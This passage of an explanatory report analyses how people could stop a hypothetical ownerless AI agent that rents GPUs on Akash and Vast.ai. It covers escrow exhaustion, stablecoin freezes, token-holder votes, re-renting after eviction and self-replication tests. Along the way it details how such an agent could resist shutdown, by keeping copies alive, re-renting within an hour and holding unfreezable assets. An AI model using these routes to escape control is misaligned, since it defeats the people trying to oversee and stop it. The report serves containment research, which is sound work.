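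On Akash, if only some validators refused the agent's transactions, the main effect would be delay. If validators responsible for 90% of new blocks left the transactions out and the rest included them, the agent would wait an average of ten blocks, or about a minute. To exclude the agent completely, enough validators would also have to reject other validators' blocks that contained its transactions. Even then, its containers could keep running on money already in escrow.

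### The web address that a host supplies

By default, each service in an Akash container gets its own subdomain under the host's domain. If the host withdrew that subdomain, an agent that earned money from visitors would lose that income. But as with a suspended domain name, the container would keep running and could still connect to other computers. The example tenant's other three copies would remain reachable, because their addresses are under other hosts' domains.

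Tenants can attach their own domain names if the host supports it, and some hosts offer a dedicated IP address. Traffic that arrives either way still has to reach the host's machine, so the host can block it, but an outside company that disables only the default address can't. If a registrar suspended the host's entire domain to block one tenant, it would also cut off visitors to every other tenant who relied on an address under that domain.

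A host-supplied address makes some complaints much easier to trace. If the agent put a phishing page on its default address, the address would identify both the host's domain and the service, so the host wouldn't have to work out which tenant was responsible. Akash Network also publishes a list of hosts that anyone can read without logging in, with a contact email for those that have provided one, so a victim could write to the right host the same day. The address wouldn't help a victim of password guessing, who sees only the host's IP address.

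## Running out of escrow and frozen stablecoins

A tenant that loses its front-end can keep its containers until its escrow runs out, when they stop automatically. This happens without anyone having to make a decision, even if no one has detected the agent. A stablecoin issuer can sometimes make the containers stop sooner by freezing the tenant's wallet. But Akash stopped taking stablecoins directly in March 2026, and freezing a wallet doesn't take back money the tenant has already deposited.

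### How escrow pays a host

Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* explains that the chain creates an escrow account for each deployment and pays the host from it for every block. According to an older Akash Network page, the escrow account avoids the need for a separate transfer for each block, and the host can withdraw its earnings at any time.

When the escrow balance reaches zero, the containers stop at once and the lease is marked "insufficient_funds". Adding money doesn't restart them. Under Akash Network's rules, a reclamation window doesn't delay the shutdown, even if the host has promised weeks of notice. An older documentation page describes closing an unpaid lease as the host's choice, while the current documentation describes it as automatic. A host could presumably keep running the containers for free, but it would have no obvious reason to.

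The time left is the balance divided by the total hourly rent:

t = B / (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n),

where B is the money in escrow and each r is one host's hourly price. For the example tenant, this is $5,000 / $16 = 312.5 hours, or about 13 days. The true figure is about three hours lower, because Akash charges by the block and its blocks arrive slightly faster than every six seconds.

This calculation treats the four leases as one deployment with one deposit, which Akash allows even when the hosts are different. If the agent created four deployments with $1,250 each, they would also last 312.5 hours. But if one host then evicted the agent, the unspent money from that deployment would fund the other three copies only if the agent moved it.

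A deposit of $5,000 is small by Akash's standards. Akash Network recommends that tenants deposit enough to keep a long-running service going for 30 to 90 days without anyone adding money. For the example tenant, that would be between $11,520 and $34,560. The minimum deposit is about $5, which would last the example tenant less than 19 minutes.

Akash doesn't warn tenants when their escrow is low. Murty's *Automatic Escrow Top-Up* reports that early Akash applications often went offline without warning when their escrow ran out. Console now tops up escrow automatically for users who pay by card, but tenants who use their own wallets have to watch the balance themselves. A capable agent could easily do this, but a mediocre one might let its escrow run out and lose its containers even with plenty of money in its wallet.

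### Income and outside funding

If the agent earns money and deposits it, the formula becomes

t = B / (c − y),

where c is the total hourly rent and y is hourly income. If y is at least as large as c, the deposit never runs out.

| Hourly income | Share of rent covered | Time until the deposit is empty |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 13 days |
| $0.32 | 2% | 13.3 days |
| $8 | 50% | 26 days |
| $12 | 75% | 52 days |
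| $15 | 94% | 208 days |
| $16 | 100% | Never |

The agent described earlier that earned back about 2% of its costs would gain roughly six hours. Income adds much time only when it covers most of the rent.

Evicting one copy of the agent could therefore make it harder to get rid of than leaving every copy running. Suppose the agent earns $12 an hour, regardless of how many copies are running. With four hosts, it runs out of money in 52 days. If one host evicts it, its rent falls to $12 an hour, the same as its income, and the other three copies can run indefinitely.

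People other than the tenant can also fund a deployment. Akash Network's *Multi-depositor escrow account* describes a change completed in October 2025 that lets a deployment draw on several sources of money instead of keeping the same depositor for its entire life. The owner of another wallet can authorize the tenant to deposit up to a fixed sum from that wallet. Akash Network's *Q4 2025 Report* presents the change as a way for grant programmes and similar groups to fund a deployment without owning the workload. An agent could therefore have a sponsor even if nobody is answerable for what it does.

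The sponsor can't add the money alone, because the deployment's owner has to sign each deposit. If the only program with the agent's key was in a container that has stopped, the authorization is useless. But while the agent is running, $1,000 from a sponsor pays for another 62.5 hours. The authorization is also on the blockchain, so anyone looking for a person connected with the agent has a second wallet to investigate.

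### Prepaid credit on Vast.ai

On Vast.ai, one prepaid balance covers everything the tenant rents, so all four of the example tenant's machines would stop together. The formula is the same except for the added storage charge.

Running out of credit is easier to reverse on Vast.ai than on Akash. Vast.ai keeps the files of stopped containers, so a tenant who adds credit can restart the containers if the GPUs are still free. According to *Managing Instances*, a restart that takes more than 30 seconds probably means someone else has rented the GPU. Once the rental contract expires, the containers can't restart, and Vast.ai may delete their files 48 hours later.

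An agent whose copies have all stopped can't log in to restart itself. A sponsor or a program running elsewhere, with access to the account, would have to do it. So if an ownerless agent runs out of Vast.ai credit, its files may survive for some time with nobody to use them.

### What Akash accepts in late 2026

Akash originally took payment only in its own token, AKT. Because AKT's price fluctuates, the network later let tenants pay in approved stablecoins such as USDC, which the company Circle issues. According to Akash Network, tenants spent $3,154,814 in 2025, of which $806,726 (about 26%) was in USDC.

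Direct stablecoin payments helped Akash grow but reduced demand for AKT, as Javed (2026), in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash*, explains. An upgrade scheduled for 23 March 2026 therefore replaced them with ACT, the compute credit in which Akash now prices leases. A tenant buys ACT by giving up AKT at the current market price. In Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, the specification for the change,

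ACT received = AKT given up × price of AKT in dollars.

At the specification's example price of $1.14 per AKT, the example tenant would need about 4,386 AKT for its $5,000 deposit, ignoring a possible fee of up to 0.25%. Tenants can't sell ACT or send it to each other, only spend it on leases or convert it back to AKT.

Akash's descriptions of what hosts receive differ. Under the specification, hosts receive AKT. According to Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing*, they receive ACT, which Javed explains they can convert to AKT. Neither version involves a stablecoin.

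Tenants pay in ACT except when its backing runs low. The AKT they exchange for ACT goes into a vault, and if the vault's value falls below 90% of the outstanding ACT, the chain stops creating more. Tenants can then add AKT directly to their escrow, and payments to hosts continue. A crash in the price of AKT therefore shouldn't evict anyone who has money left.

It is unclear what happened to leases still paying in USDC when the change took effect, or how tenants will pay after Akash moves to Solana. Issuers on Solana can create tokens with or without a power to freeze them, so the choice of payment token could matter for eviction.

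### How an issuer freezes an address

Circle and Tether, the issuer of the stablecoin USDT, can each add an address to a blacklist in the program that runs its coin. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) points out that a company can lose the use of its stablecoins this way even if it keeps its own keys. So can an agent that has sole control of its wallet.

Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), which reconstructs every freeze from blockchain records, finds that people paid $918 million into USDT addresses that Tether had already frozen. BlockSec's *$1.26 Billion Frozen USDT Blacklisting on Ethereum and Tron in 2025* describes a frozen address as unable to send or receive, but the transactions are better evidence. An agent that charged for its work in USDT could therefore keep receiving payments that it couldn't spend and its customers couldn't get back. A blocked USDC address can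 neither send nor receive, according to CryptoNewz's *Tether Freezes $3.3B USDT as New Data Shows 30x Gap With USDC*.

AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* describes Tether as freezing funds proactively, working with police and companies that trace cryptocurrency, and Circle as doing so only in response to court orders and regulatory sanctions. The totals in Batycka's *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge*, which come from AMLBot's data, are consistent with this.

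| | Tether (USDT) | Circle (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to a freeze | Police requests or its own decision | Court orders, sanctions and regulators' orders |
| Addresses frozen, 2023–2025 | 7,268 | 372 |
| Amount frozen, 2023–2025 | About $3.3 billion | About $109 million |
| Addresses frozen on Ethereum, all years to August 2026 | 3,068 | 808 |
| Share of those later released | 11.3% | 27.6% |

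The last two rows come from Bitquery and cover only the Ethereum blockchain, although Tether now carries out most of its freezes on Tron.

Tether's terms allow a freeze for "risk-control considerations" as well as when the law requires one, so it could probably choose to freeze an ownerless agent's wallet. Circle would need an order from a court or another authority. A GPU host could complain to either company, but there is no sign that a complaint alone would get a wallet frozen.

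An agent with $5,000 would hold far less than the median balance at the moment Tether froze an address, which was $53,300 on Ethereum and $64,744 on Tron. But Tether also freezes smaller balances, and about 18% of the frozen Tron addresses that held any USDT had less than $1,000.

### How long a freeze takes

A blockchain records when a freeze takes effect but not when somebody asked for it, so outsiders can't measure the delay between the two. The fastest dated freeze followed the attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Tether claims to have frozen more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of the attack, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). In April, Tether froze $344 million at two addresses after receiving information from US authorities. The US Treasury's sanctions office publicly linked the addresses to Iran's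 central bank the next day.

These cases involved huge sums and powerful organizations, so they are a poor guide to how quickly Tether would act against an agent renting eight GPUs. Bitquery's figures also include ordinary cases. In 2026, about four-fifths of freezes came more than a week after the address first received money. This doesn't measure how quickly Tether responds to complaints, because an address may do nothing suspicious for months. On Ethereum, 41% of the money had already left when Tether froze an address within a week of its first receiving funds, and 88% had left when the freeze came after more than six months. On Tron, the figures were 72% and 99%.

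Some of that money left through ordinary spending. The example tenant would itself spend $2,688 on rent in its first week.

Tether has been most thorough at freezing addresses that someone else had already identified. Bitquery checked 180 addresses on the US sanctions list and found that Tether had frozen all of them. Nobody publishes a comparable list of the other 10,865 addresses Tether has frozen, and Bitquery attributes the delays in freezing to the difficulty of finding such addresses.

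Carrying out the decision to freeze funds can add further delay. Bitquery describes a single key that controls freezes, but BlockSec describes a wallet that needs several signatures, with a gap between proposing a freeze and executing it. BlockSec is probably right, since it analysed 8,310 such proposals made between November 2017 and February 2026. The proposals are public, and the owners of the targeted wallets moved about $215.5 million out before the freezes took effect.

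Mistakes take much longer to correct. Tether has released 1,303 (12%) of the 11,045 frozen addresses in Bitquery's data, after a median of 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* puts the share at only 3.6%, but Bitquery's figure is easier to trust because Bitquery counts releases on both blockchains and explains its method.

Bitquery concludes that the released addresses were mostly frozen in error, because tracing companies had flagged only four of them as illicit. But the same companies had flagged only about 5% of the addresses that remain frozen, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that an owner was innocent. Still, a legitimate GPU customer that waited even 49 days would run out of a 13-day deposit long before getting its money back.

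### Money already in escrow

Freezing the tenant's stablecoin wallet doesn't affect its Akash escrow, because the deposit is in ACT, which neither Circle nor Tether issues or controls. To pay for a lease with USDC, the tenant has to exchange it for AKT and then convert the AKT into ACT. A freeze before the exchange blocks the payment, but after the exchange the USDC belongs to whoever sold the tenant the AKT.

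On Vast.ai, a tenant's credit is an entry in the company's accounts, so if Circle froze the tenant's wallet after the tenant had bought credit, the containers would keep running until that credit ran out.

Freezing the escrow itself would have been possible when Akash tenants paid in USDC, but probably not for one tenant alone. Akash records each deployment's deposit separately, but blockchains built with the Cosmos SDK, as Akash is, commonly hold all the underlying coins in one shared account. If Akash's USDC was in such an account, blacklisting that account would have stopped payments from every tenant using USDC. Together those tenants spent an average of about $2,200 a day in 2025, compared with the example tenant's $384.

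An issuer would have little reason to do that much damage to remove one agent, though it might for a very large theft. Since the change to ACT, new deposits contain no coin that an outside issuer can freeze. If a marketplace keeps its tenants' stablecoins in a shared account, an issuer could still freeze that account.

### Assets no issuer can freeze

Bitcoin has no issuer, so no company can blacklist a bitcoin address. The same is true of AKT on Akash's current blockchain, unless the network changes its rules. Circle and Tether therefore can't freeze savings that an agent holds in bitcoin or AKT.

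An agent that saves in AKT risks losing money if the price falls. If it kept $10,000 in AKT and the price dropped from $1.14 to $0.90, its savings would buy about $7,900 of computing. At $16 an hour, that is 493 hours instead of 625. Holding ACT avoids this risk because its value is tied to the dollar, but an agent can spend ACT only on leases.

An agent with bitcoin also needs someone to exchange it. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* says that Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, can suspend accounts and stop transactions under its user agreement. An exchange could therefore block a trade even though nobody can freeze the bitcoin itself. The agent could then try another exchange, but a holder of frozen USDC can't switch issuers.

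These differences make freezes more useful against some agents than others. The agent described earlier that rented a virtual machine on Conway Cloud paid in USDC, so a freeze would have cut off its usual way of paying. An agent that earns AKT and spends ACT would hold nothing that a stablecoin issuer could freeze.

### The example tenant with its money frozen

Suppose the agent has $5,000 in escrow on Akash and $10,000 in USDC in an Ethereum wallet. If it earns nothing, the $15,000 total pays for 937.5 hours, or about 39 days.

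If Circle freezes the wallet on the first day, the four hosts continue to earn $4 an hour each, and the containers run until the deposit is empty 13 days later. The freeze prevents the agent from paying for another 26 days of computing. If the agent had already converted the $10,000 to ACT, the freeze would not have reduced the computing time.

The escrow could be frozen too only if the agent's marketplace held deposits in USDC, as Akash did before March 2026. The hosts would then stop receiving money immediately, but the containers might keep running. If the marketplace's software treated a blocked payment as an empty balance, the containers would probably stop within a minute. If it still showed $5,000 on deposit, they could run until a host tried to withdraw its earnings and failed. A host that withdrew once a week might provide up to $672 of free computing before noticing.

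| Situation | Time until the containers stop | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | About 39 days | Calculated from wallet and deposit |
| Wallet frozen on the first day | About 13 days | Calculated from the deposit |
| Wallet and escrow frozen | From under a minute to a week or more | Estimated; not possible with ACT |

### Why somebody has to find the agent first

To freeze an agent's stablecoins, an issuer needs the address that holds them and a reason that its own policy accepts. An Akash host knows which wallet holds the lease, but that wallet may contain only AKT and ACT, so somebody would have to trace the money back to an address with stablecoins in it. Even then, an agent that had harmed nobody wouldn't be on a sanctions list, and a court would need legal grounds for an order against it.

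The time it takes to stop the agent by freezing its wallet is therefore

T = N + D + F + B / c,

where N and D are again the times to notice and to decide, F is the time for the issuer to act, and B / c is how long the remaining escrow lasts. If noticing and deciding take two days in total and the issuer acts in 30 minutes, an agent that has just deposited $5,000 still runs for about 15 days. Hosts that reached the same decision after two days, and hadn't agreed to a reclamation window, could stop it within about a minute. Anyone who knows where the agent is running should therefore contact the hosts first and use a freeze to limit what it can spend afterwards.

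A freeze is more useful when nobody knows where the agent is running. Someone whom the agent has tricked into sending USDT can report the payment address to the issuer, but can't use it to identify any of the four hosts. The victim of a password-guessing attack has an IP address to report but no wallet.

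## Removal by token-holder vote

AKT holders can change Akash's rules by vote, and the change applies to every host and tenant at once. But no existing type of vote can close a single tenant's lease. Token holders would first have to approve new software to make that possible, and an ordinary vote takes seven days, more than half the time the example tenant's deposit lasts.

### From deposit to result

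Anyone with enough AKT can submit a proposal, including an agent. Valopers' *Parameters of Akash* gives these settings as of December 2025:

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Deposit | 1,000 AKT within 14 days |
| Voting period | 7 days |
| Quorum | At least 33.4% of staked AKT votes |
| Approval | More than 50% "yes", ignoring abstentions |
| Veto | Fails if more than 33.4% of votes are "no with veto" |

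Only staked AKT counts in the vote, meaning tokens that holders have locked up to support a validator. The validator votes on their behalf unless they vote themselves. Bringing a proposal to a vote requires a minimum deposit of 1,000 AKT, or $1,140 at the example price of $1.14 per AKT. According to Cosmos, the project behind the software Akash is built with, other holders can contribute to the deposit, and voting begins once the total reaches the minimum. If it never does, the chain deletes the proposal and destroys the deposit. A proposer who pays the full amount on the first day doesn't have to wait for contributions.

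Token-holder votes can be quick. Akash Network's proposal *Akash Mainnet 14 Upgrade* (2025) was submitted on 20 October, voting closed on 28 October, and the upgrade was due later that day, just under eight days after submission. Nobody voted against it, and turnout was 56.88%.

That upgrade also introduced expedited proposals. *Akash Mainnet 14* (Murty, 2025) says they let urgent changes pass "in a fraction of the time" but gives no figures. By default, the Cosmos software allows one day for an expedited vote and requires a two-thirds majority, but each chain can choose its own values, and it is unclear what Akash chose. Cosmos documentation on pkg.go.dev says an expedited proposal that falls short becomes an ordinary one and voting starts again. If the expedited vote lasted one day, a proposal that failed it would take eight days in total, including the seven-day ordinary vote.

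### What votes can already change

Some votes change a setting, which the chain updates automatically when voting ends. For example, Akash Network's *Decrease the minimum deposit amount for deployment and bid transactions* (2024) cut that deposit from 5 AKT to 0.5 AKT. Since the 2023 upgrade described in Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 6 Upgrade*, holders have also been able to add or remove payment currencies and set the fees on them.

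These settings apply to every tenant, so they are poorly suited to removing just one. If holders raised the minimum deposit to $10,000, the example tenant couldn't open another deployment with its $5,000, but other small customers couldn't open one either.

Token holders can also vote to change the limits on reclamation windows, the notice periods that hosts and tenants agree on. The chain checks those limits when a tenant creates a deployment and when a host bids. If one of the agent's hosts had already promised 30 days' notice, a later vote to lower the maximum to one day would not release the host from that promise.

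AEP-86, the proposed verification system, would give token holders more powers, all of them over auditors and hosts. Holders would approve each auditor by vote, and the auditor would post a bond of between 1,000 and 100,000 AKT, depending on the highest tier it could award. Holders would have to reapprove auditors every six to 24 months. They could also dismiss an auditor, cancel a host's ratings, or cancel every rating an auditor had issued and confiscate its whole bond.

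The closest power token holders have to eviction is confiscating ("slashing") any fraction of a host's bond. Under AEP-86, slashing is meant for hosts that misrepresent their hardware or break a published service guarantee. But the reason given in a slashing proposal is free text, and the specification doesn't require the chain to check it. Holders could therefore threaten to slash a host that refused to evict an agent.

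For many hosts this would be a weak threat. Unrated hosts post nothing, and a host with eight GPUs at Level 2 would post 400 AKT, or $456 at the example price, which is less than five days of the agent's rent. At Level 0 the same host would post $1,824 worth, or 19 days of rent.

A host might also escape the penalty altogether. As written, AEP-86 slashes a fraction of the "bonded amount", which a withdrawal reduces immediately, even though the host waits 21 days for its money. A host that saw the proposal could withdraw its bond during the seven days of voting. It would lose the ratings that depended on the bond, but it could keep the AKT and the agent.

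### Why closing one lease needs new software

AEP-82, Akash Network's specification for reclamation windows, lists every way a lease can end, and none involves a vote. When a proposal passes, the chain carries it out from its own account. That account is neither the tenant's nor the host's, so it can't sign the message that closes their lease.

Developers could add such a route. Cosmos' *Concepts* explains that they can define new types of proposal whose code can make arbitrary changes to the chain's records. A one-off upgrade could also close a particular lease without creating a lasting power to close leases. Upgrades have changed lease records before. The March 2026 upgrade, described in Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 16 Upgrade*, converted every deployment, bid and lease to a new format.

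Reclamation windows give some idea of how long it would take to add a permanent new power. They required a new kind of lease status, which token holders approved as part of Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 18 Upgrade* (2026). The specification dates from 22 April 2026, and Akash marked the feature complete on 11 June, 50 days later. Code to close a single lease would be much simpler, and a developer might write it in a day or two, but token holders would still have to vote on it.

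The table counts from the day somebody submits the proposal, except in the last row.

| Route | Time to effect | Basis | Example tenant's spending by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | 7 days | Fixed by rule | $2,688 |
| Expedited vote | Perhaps 1 day | Estimated from the software's default | $384 |
| Upgrade with finished software | Just under 8 days | Timetable of the October 2025 upgrade | About $3,000 |
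| New feature, from specification to release | 50 days | Recorded dates for reclamation windows | All $5,000 |

After the vote, validators have to run the new software. For the October upgrade, Akash Network's *Akash v1.0.0 Node Upgrade Guide* (2025) listed a software release about 48 hours ahead and an expected downtime of 60–90 minutes. Hosts can't close leases on the chain during such downtime, though the containers on their machines should keep running.

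A successful vote doesn't always settle the details. In September 2026, holders of ZetaChain's token voted 99.4% in favor of shutting down its blockchain, which also uses Cosmos software. The Block's *ZetaChain votes to shut down Layer 1 network* (2026) reports that the chain kept running because a second proposal still had to set the block at which it would stop. A vote to remove "the rogue agent" from Akash would have the same problem unless the proposal identified the agent's leases and included the code to close them.

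Validators can also act before a vote. They privately received a security fix as a finished program before the March 2026 upgrade made it public. If validators with more than two-thirds of the stake agreed, they could presumably install a patch in the same way to close a lease. They could also obstruct a removal. KYVE, another Cosmos-based network, acknowledges in its governance documentation that a third of validators can always defeat a proposal outside the formal vote, for instance by censoring transactions.

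Any such power might also be short-lived, because it is unclear how Akash's token holders will enforce their decisions after the planned move to Solana, which they approved with 97% support.

### From a closed lease to a stopped container

Even with new software, a vote could change only the blockchain's records. The containers run on the hosts' machines, which validators cannot access.

Most hosts would probably comply automatically, because their software deletes a tenant's containers when it detects that the lease has closed. A vote would therefore be most useful against hosts that hadn't noticed the agent or hadn't made the effort to remove it. All four of the example tenant's leases could close in the same block, and new software could override a 30-day reclamation window.

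A host that wanted to keep the agent could interfere with the deletion or restart the containers. It would no longer receive the agent's $4 an hour through Akash, so it would have to run the agent for free or arrange payment privately. If the vote also took away the host's rating, the host would have less to lose by leaving the marketplace and continuing to run the agent.

### Votes against a single target

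The Internet Computer, a blockchain that runs hosted programs (called canisters), comes closest to eviction by vote. Holders of its ICP token can vote to uninstall a canister's code, and they have voted on such removals. Voting normally lasts four days, but a proposal can pass sooner if more than half of all voting power supports it. Independent operators own the machines, as on Akash. But the machines run the chain's own software, which executes the canisters and applies the result of the vote, so an operator can't easily keep a removed canister running. On Akash, the host controls the program that runs the containers, which is separate from the blockchain.

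Token holders on Juno, another chain built with Cosmos software, used votes to take tokens from one investor. Juno had given away tokens in 2021 with a limit of 50,000 per recipient, but this investor collected far more through dozens of wallets. In March 2022, Proposal 16 asked whether to cut his holding to the limit. It passed with about 41% voting yes, 34% voting no, and most of the rest abstaining. The vote was only advisory, so it did not move any tokens.

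A second vote, Proposal 20, approved the software change in late April. In early May, roughly seven weeks after the first vote, the upgrade removed about 3 million JUNO, then worth around $36 million. Validators had installed the code without noticing a copying error, which sent the tokens to an address that nobody controlled, and Juno needed another upgrade to correct this. A similar error on Akash could close an uninvolved user's lease, and that user might lose data that a later vote could not restore.

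The facts about the investor were also in dispute. He said he had been managing the money for other people. If so, the limit might have applied to each of them separately. Token holders had to judge his claim as outsiders, much as they would have to judge whether anyone was responsible for an agent.

Validators on the Sui blockchain acted much faster. On 22 May 2025, thieves took more than $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Within hours, and without a vote, validators were refusing transactions from the thieves' addresses, which trapped about $160 million. Moving the trapped money did require a vote, and by 29 May one with about 91% of the stake in favour had approved an upgrade to recover it.

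The Sui case is an imperfect precedent for an agent that rents GPUs. Refusing a thief's transactions stops the thief from spending, but a tenant's containers would keep running, paid for from its escrow. The theft was also enormous, obvious and publicly visible on the chain, whereas an agent's attacks from a rented GPU wouldn't appear on Akash's chain.

### Whether Akash should add the power

A vote would be public and would bind the whole marketplace. The proposer would set out the accusation and other people would have a week to dispute it, whereas four hosts who each evict a tenant quietly need not explain themselves to anyone. Another advantage is that a vote could remove a tenant that every host wanted to keep for the rent.

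The most obvious objection is that votes are slow. A week is far too long if an agent is attacking other computers, and the agent could read the proposal and prepare. An expedited vote would help, but people would still have to notice the agent, collect evidence and write the proposal. Supporters could reply that hosts can stop containers within minutes, so votes needn't handle emergencies and would instead be for tenants that hosts had decided to leave alone.

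Critics can also object that too few voters might decide a removal. The October 2025 result implies that holders had staked about 106 million AKT. If turnout only just reached the quorum, about 18 million AKT, or 17% of the stake, could remove a tenant. Turnout has been higher in recent votes, such as the 49.76% for Akash Network's *Decentralized Cloud Foundation Operational Expenses* (2025), a spending proposal. But those votes concerned the whole network, and holders might ignore a weekly list of accused tenants. The chain also has at most 100 validators, who vote on behalf of any delegators who don't vote themselves.

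A higher quorum for removals would make it harder for a small group to evict a tenant, but a harmful tenant would be more likely to stay because too few token holders cared enough to vote.

The target could try to buy votes. The example tenant's $5,000 would buy only about 4,400 AKT, or 0.004% of the stake. To veto a proposal that had as many "yes" votes as the October upgrade (60.5 million), a target would need about 30 million additional votes. These would cost about $35 million at the example price, and more if the purchases drove the price up. Paying existing holders for their votes could be much cheaper, because they would keep their tokens and may not care about one tenant on somebody else's machine.

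The more serious danger is to lawful tenants. A business could propose removing a competitor, or holders could vote out a tenant whose work they disliked. The $1,140 deposit would discourage frivolous proposals but not a well-funded rival. Akash could limit removals to certain grounds, such as attacks on other computers, and require evidence from an auditor. But a rule that strict would prevent holders from removing a harmless agent that has no owner, and that is where a vote would add most to what hosts already do.

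If Akash's token holders want to act against harmful agents, they would probably do better to vote on a general rule than on individual tenants. For example, a rule could let a host close a lease before its reclamation window ends if an approved auditor confirms an attack. This would require new software and one vote, and hosts that later caught an attacker wouldn't have to wait a week for token holders to vote.

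## Whether an evicted tenant can rent again elsewhere

When a host closes an agent's lease, the agent's wallet is unaffected, so whether the agent can rent again depends mostly on whether any part of it is still running. If one copy survives and has money, it can probably replace a lost copy within about an hour. If every copy stops at about the same time, and no program or person elsewhere holds the wallet's key, the agent can't spend the money.

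### Re-opening an order on Akash

According to Akash Network, when a host ends a lease by closing its bid, the chain closes the tenant's order and pauses the group of services it covered. Nobody can bid on the group again until the tenant sends a message to re-open it. If the tenant closes the lease, the group stays open and the chain automatically posts a new order for the same resources.

The difference is small for an agent that is still running somewhere, because it can re-open a paused group with one transaction, which takes about six seconds. Even with an automatic order, the tenant still has to accept a bid and send the new host a manifest before the container restarts. If no copy of the agent is running, the group stays paused indefinitely.

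The rule matters more for Akash Console, which signs as the tenant for the wallets it manages. If its operator closed only an agent's leases, the chain would immediately post new orders, but closing the whole deployment would prevent that.

The host that evicted the agent could also end up running it again, because the host's software bids on re-opened orders too. The host can prevent this by putting the agent's wallet on a denylist.

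### Other hosts and other marketplaces

How long an agent can keep moving depends partly on how many hosts could take it. Akash's public list of hosts shows whether each one is online and how many of its GPUs are in use or free, so anyone can add up the totals. But a total overstates the agent's choices, because the example tenant needs two suitable GPUs free on one machine, at a price it can pay. The host in the sample entry in Akash's documentation, which has one idle RTX 4060 Ti (a gaming card with 16 GB of memory), would count towards the total, but the example tenant couldn't use it.

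It is unclear whether any marketplaces share records of the tenants they have removed. A shared list would be hard to build because marketplaces hold different details about their tenants. An Akash host has the tenant's wallet address, while Vast.ai has contact details, payment records and IP addresses. If an agent paid one marketplace from a wallet and the other with its creator's card, the two records might have no details in common.

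In a study from the American research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments improve information sharing about such incidents, including the tracking of computing resources. A government could in principle connect records that competing companies would be reluctant to share, but the study does not describe an existing system for doing so.

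### How much of the time the agent would run

If a lease lasts *U* hours on average before the host evicts the agent, and finding and setting up a replacement takes *R* hours, then in the long run a copy is running for this share of the time:

share = U / (U + R).

An *R* of about one hour is plausible for a capable agent on Akash. Re-opening the order, receiving bids and creating a lease should take one to two minutes. The new host then has to download the model. A model with 119 GB of parameters, which is about what two data-centre GPUs can run, takes about 32 minutes to download at 500 Mbps, the lowest speed Akash's current audit accepts. The rest of the hour allows for noticing the eviction and starting the model.

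The table applies the formula to each of the example tenant's four leases. The last column gives the total number of evictions across all four.

| Lease before eviction (U) | Time to replace it (R) | Share of time running | Evictions in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 hours | 1 hour | 99.6% | 12 |
| 240 hours | 24 hours | 90.9% | 11 |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 96% | 115 |
| 10 hours | 10 hours | 50% | 144 |

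Daily evictions would barely interrupt an agent that can replace a copy in an hour, even though hosts would have to detect and remove it 115 times in a month.

The formula assumes that the leases end independently, that the agent has enough money, that a copy of the agent elsewhere can always arrange the next lease, and that another host will always accept the agent. The assumption about money fails first for the example tenant. Its deposit pays for 312.5 hours on all four hosts, so with ten-day leases the money would run out after little more than one eviction per copy.

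Evictions can also make the deposit last longer. If each copy runs only half the time, the agent pays rent only half the time, and the deposit lasts 26 days instead of 13. The agent still gets about 2,500 GPU-hours in total. Frequent eviction therefore slows the agent, which may limit the harm it does in a week, but does little to reduce its total computing.

### Removing all four copies together

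With independent leases, the probability that all four copies are down at the same moment is

(R / (U + R))⁴.

The probability is about one in 3.4 billion for *U* = 240 and *R* = 1, and one in 16 for *U* = *R* = 10. The first figure is far too optimistic for a real agent, because a single complaint or news story could prompt several hosts to evict it in the same hour.

Suppose that someone ends all four leases together each time. If a copy kept elsewhere can still rent replacements, the average share of time running stays at 99.6% for the ten-day leases and 50% for the ten-hour leases. But the probability that the agent is completely down rises to R / (U + R), which is one in 241 for the ten-day leases and one in two for the ten-hour leases. Each coordinated eviction stops the agent completely, but only until the copy rents again.

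If hosts act separately, the surviving copies can replace the lost one, but if all four leases end together and no copy is running elsewhere, nothing is left to sign the next transaction and *R* becomes infinite. If this happened two days after the agent made its deposit, $4,232 would remain in escrow with no running copy to spend it. A stored file containing the agent's code and key would help only if a person or another program started it.

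Every host must evict the agent before it can replace the copies it has lost, though the evictions don't have to be simultaneous. If three hosts evict the agent on Monday and the fourth waits until Tuesday, the fourth copy has a day to rent three more machines. The earlier rule, that the agent is gone once the slowest host has acted, holds only if the agent can't rent again in the meantime. A single host that honours a 24-hour reclamation window could be enough to keep the agent running.

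Vast.ai could stop all four copies at once because they belong to one account. On Akash, the first host to find the agent could look up the wallet's other leases, contact the hosts that have published their details, and agree on a time to close their leases together. Unless the agent is attacking somebody, that host would do better to contact the others before closing its own lease.

### Tests of self-replication

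Tests can partly answer whether an agent could do all this without a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes such tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. They cover the separate skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet: obtaining a model's weights (its parameters), obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

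On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top models did best at obtaining money and computing, so they were better at renting a machine on a marketplace than at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to those copies.

AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting. Scores on separate skills can also overstate an agent's chances of completing the whole sequence. If replication took five steps and a model succeeded at each 90% of the time, it would complete all five 59% of the time. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a newer test that also combines the success rates of separate tasks, such as finding an agent's files and copying them between machines,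 so it can overstate an agent's chances in the same way.

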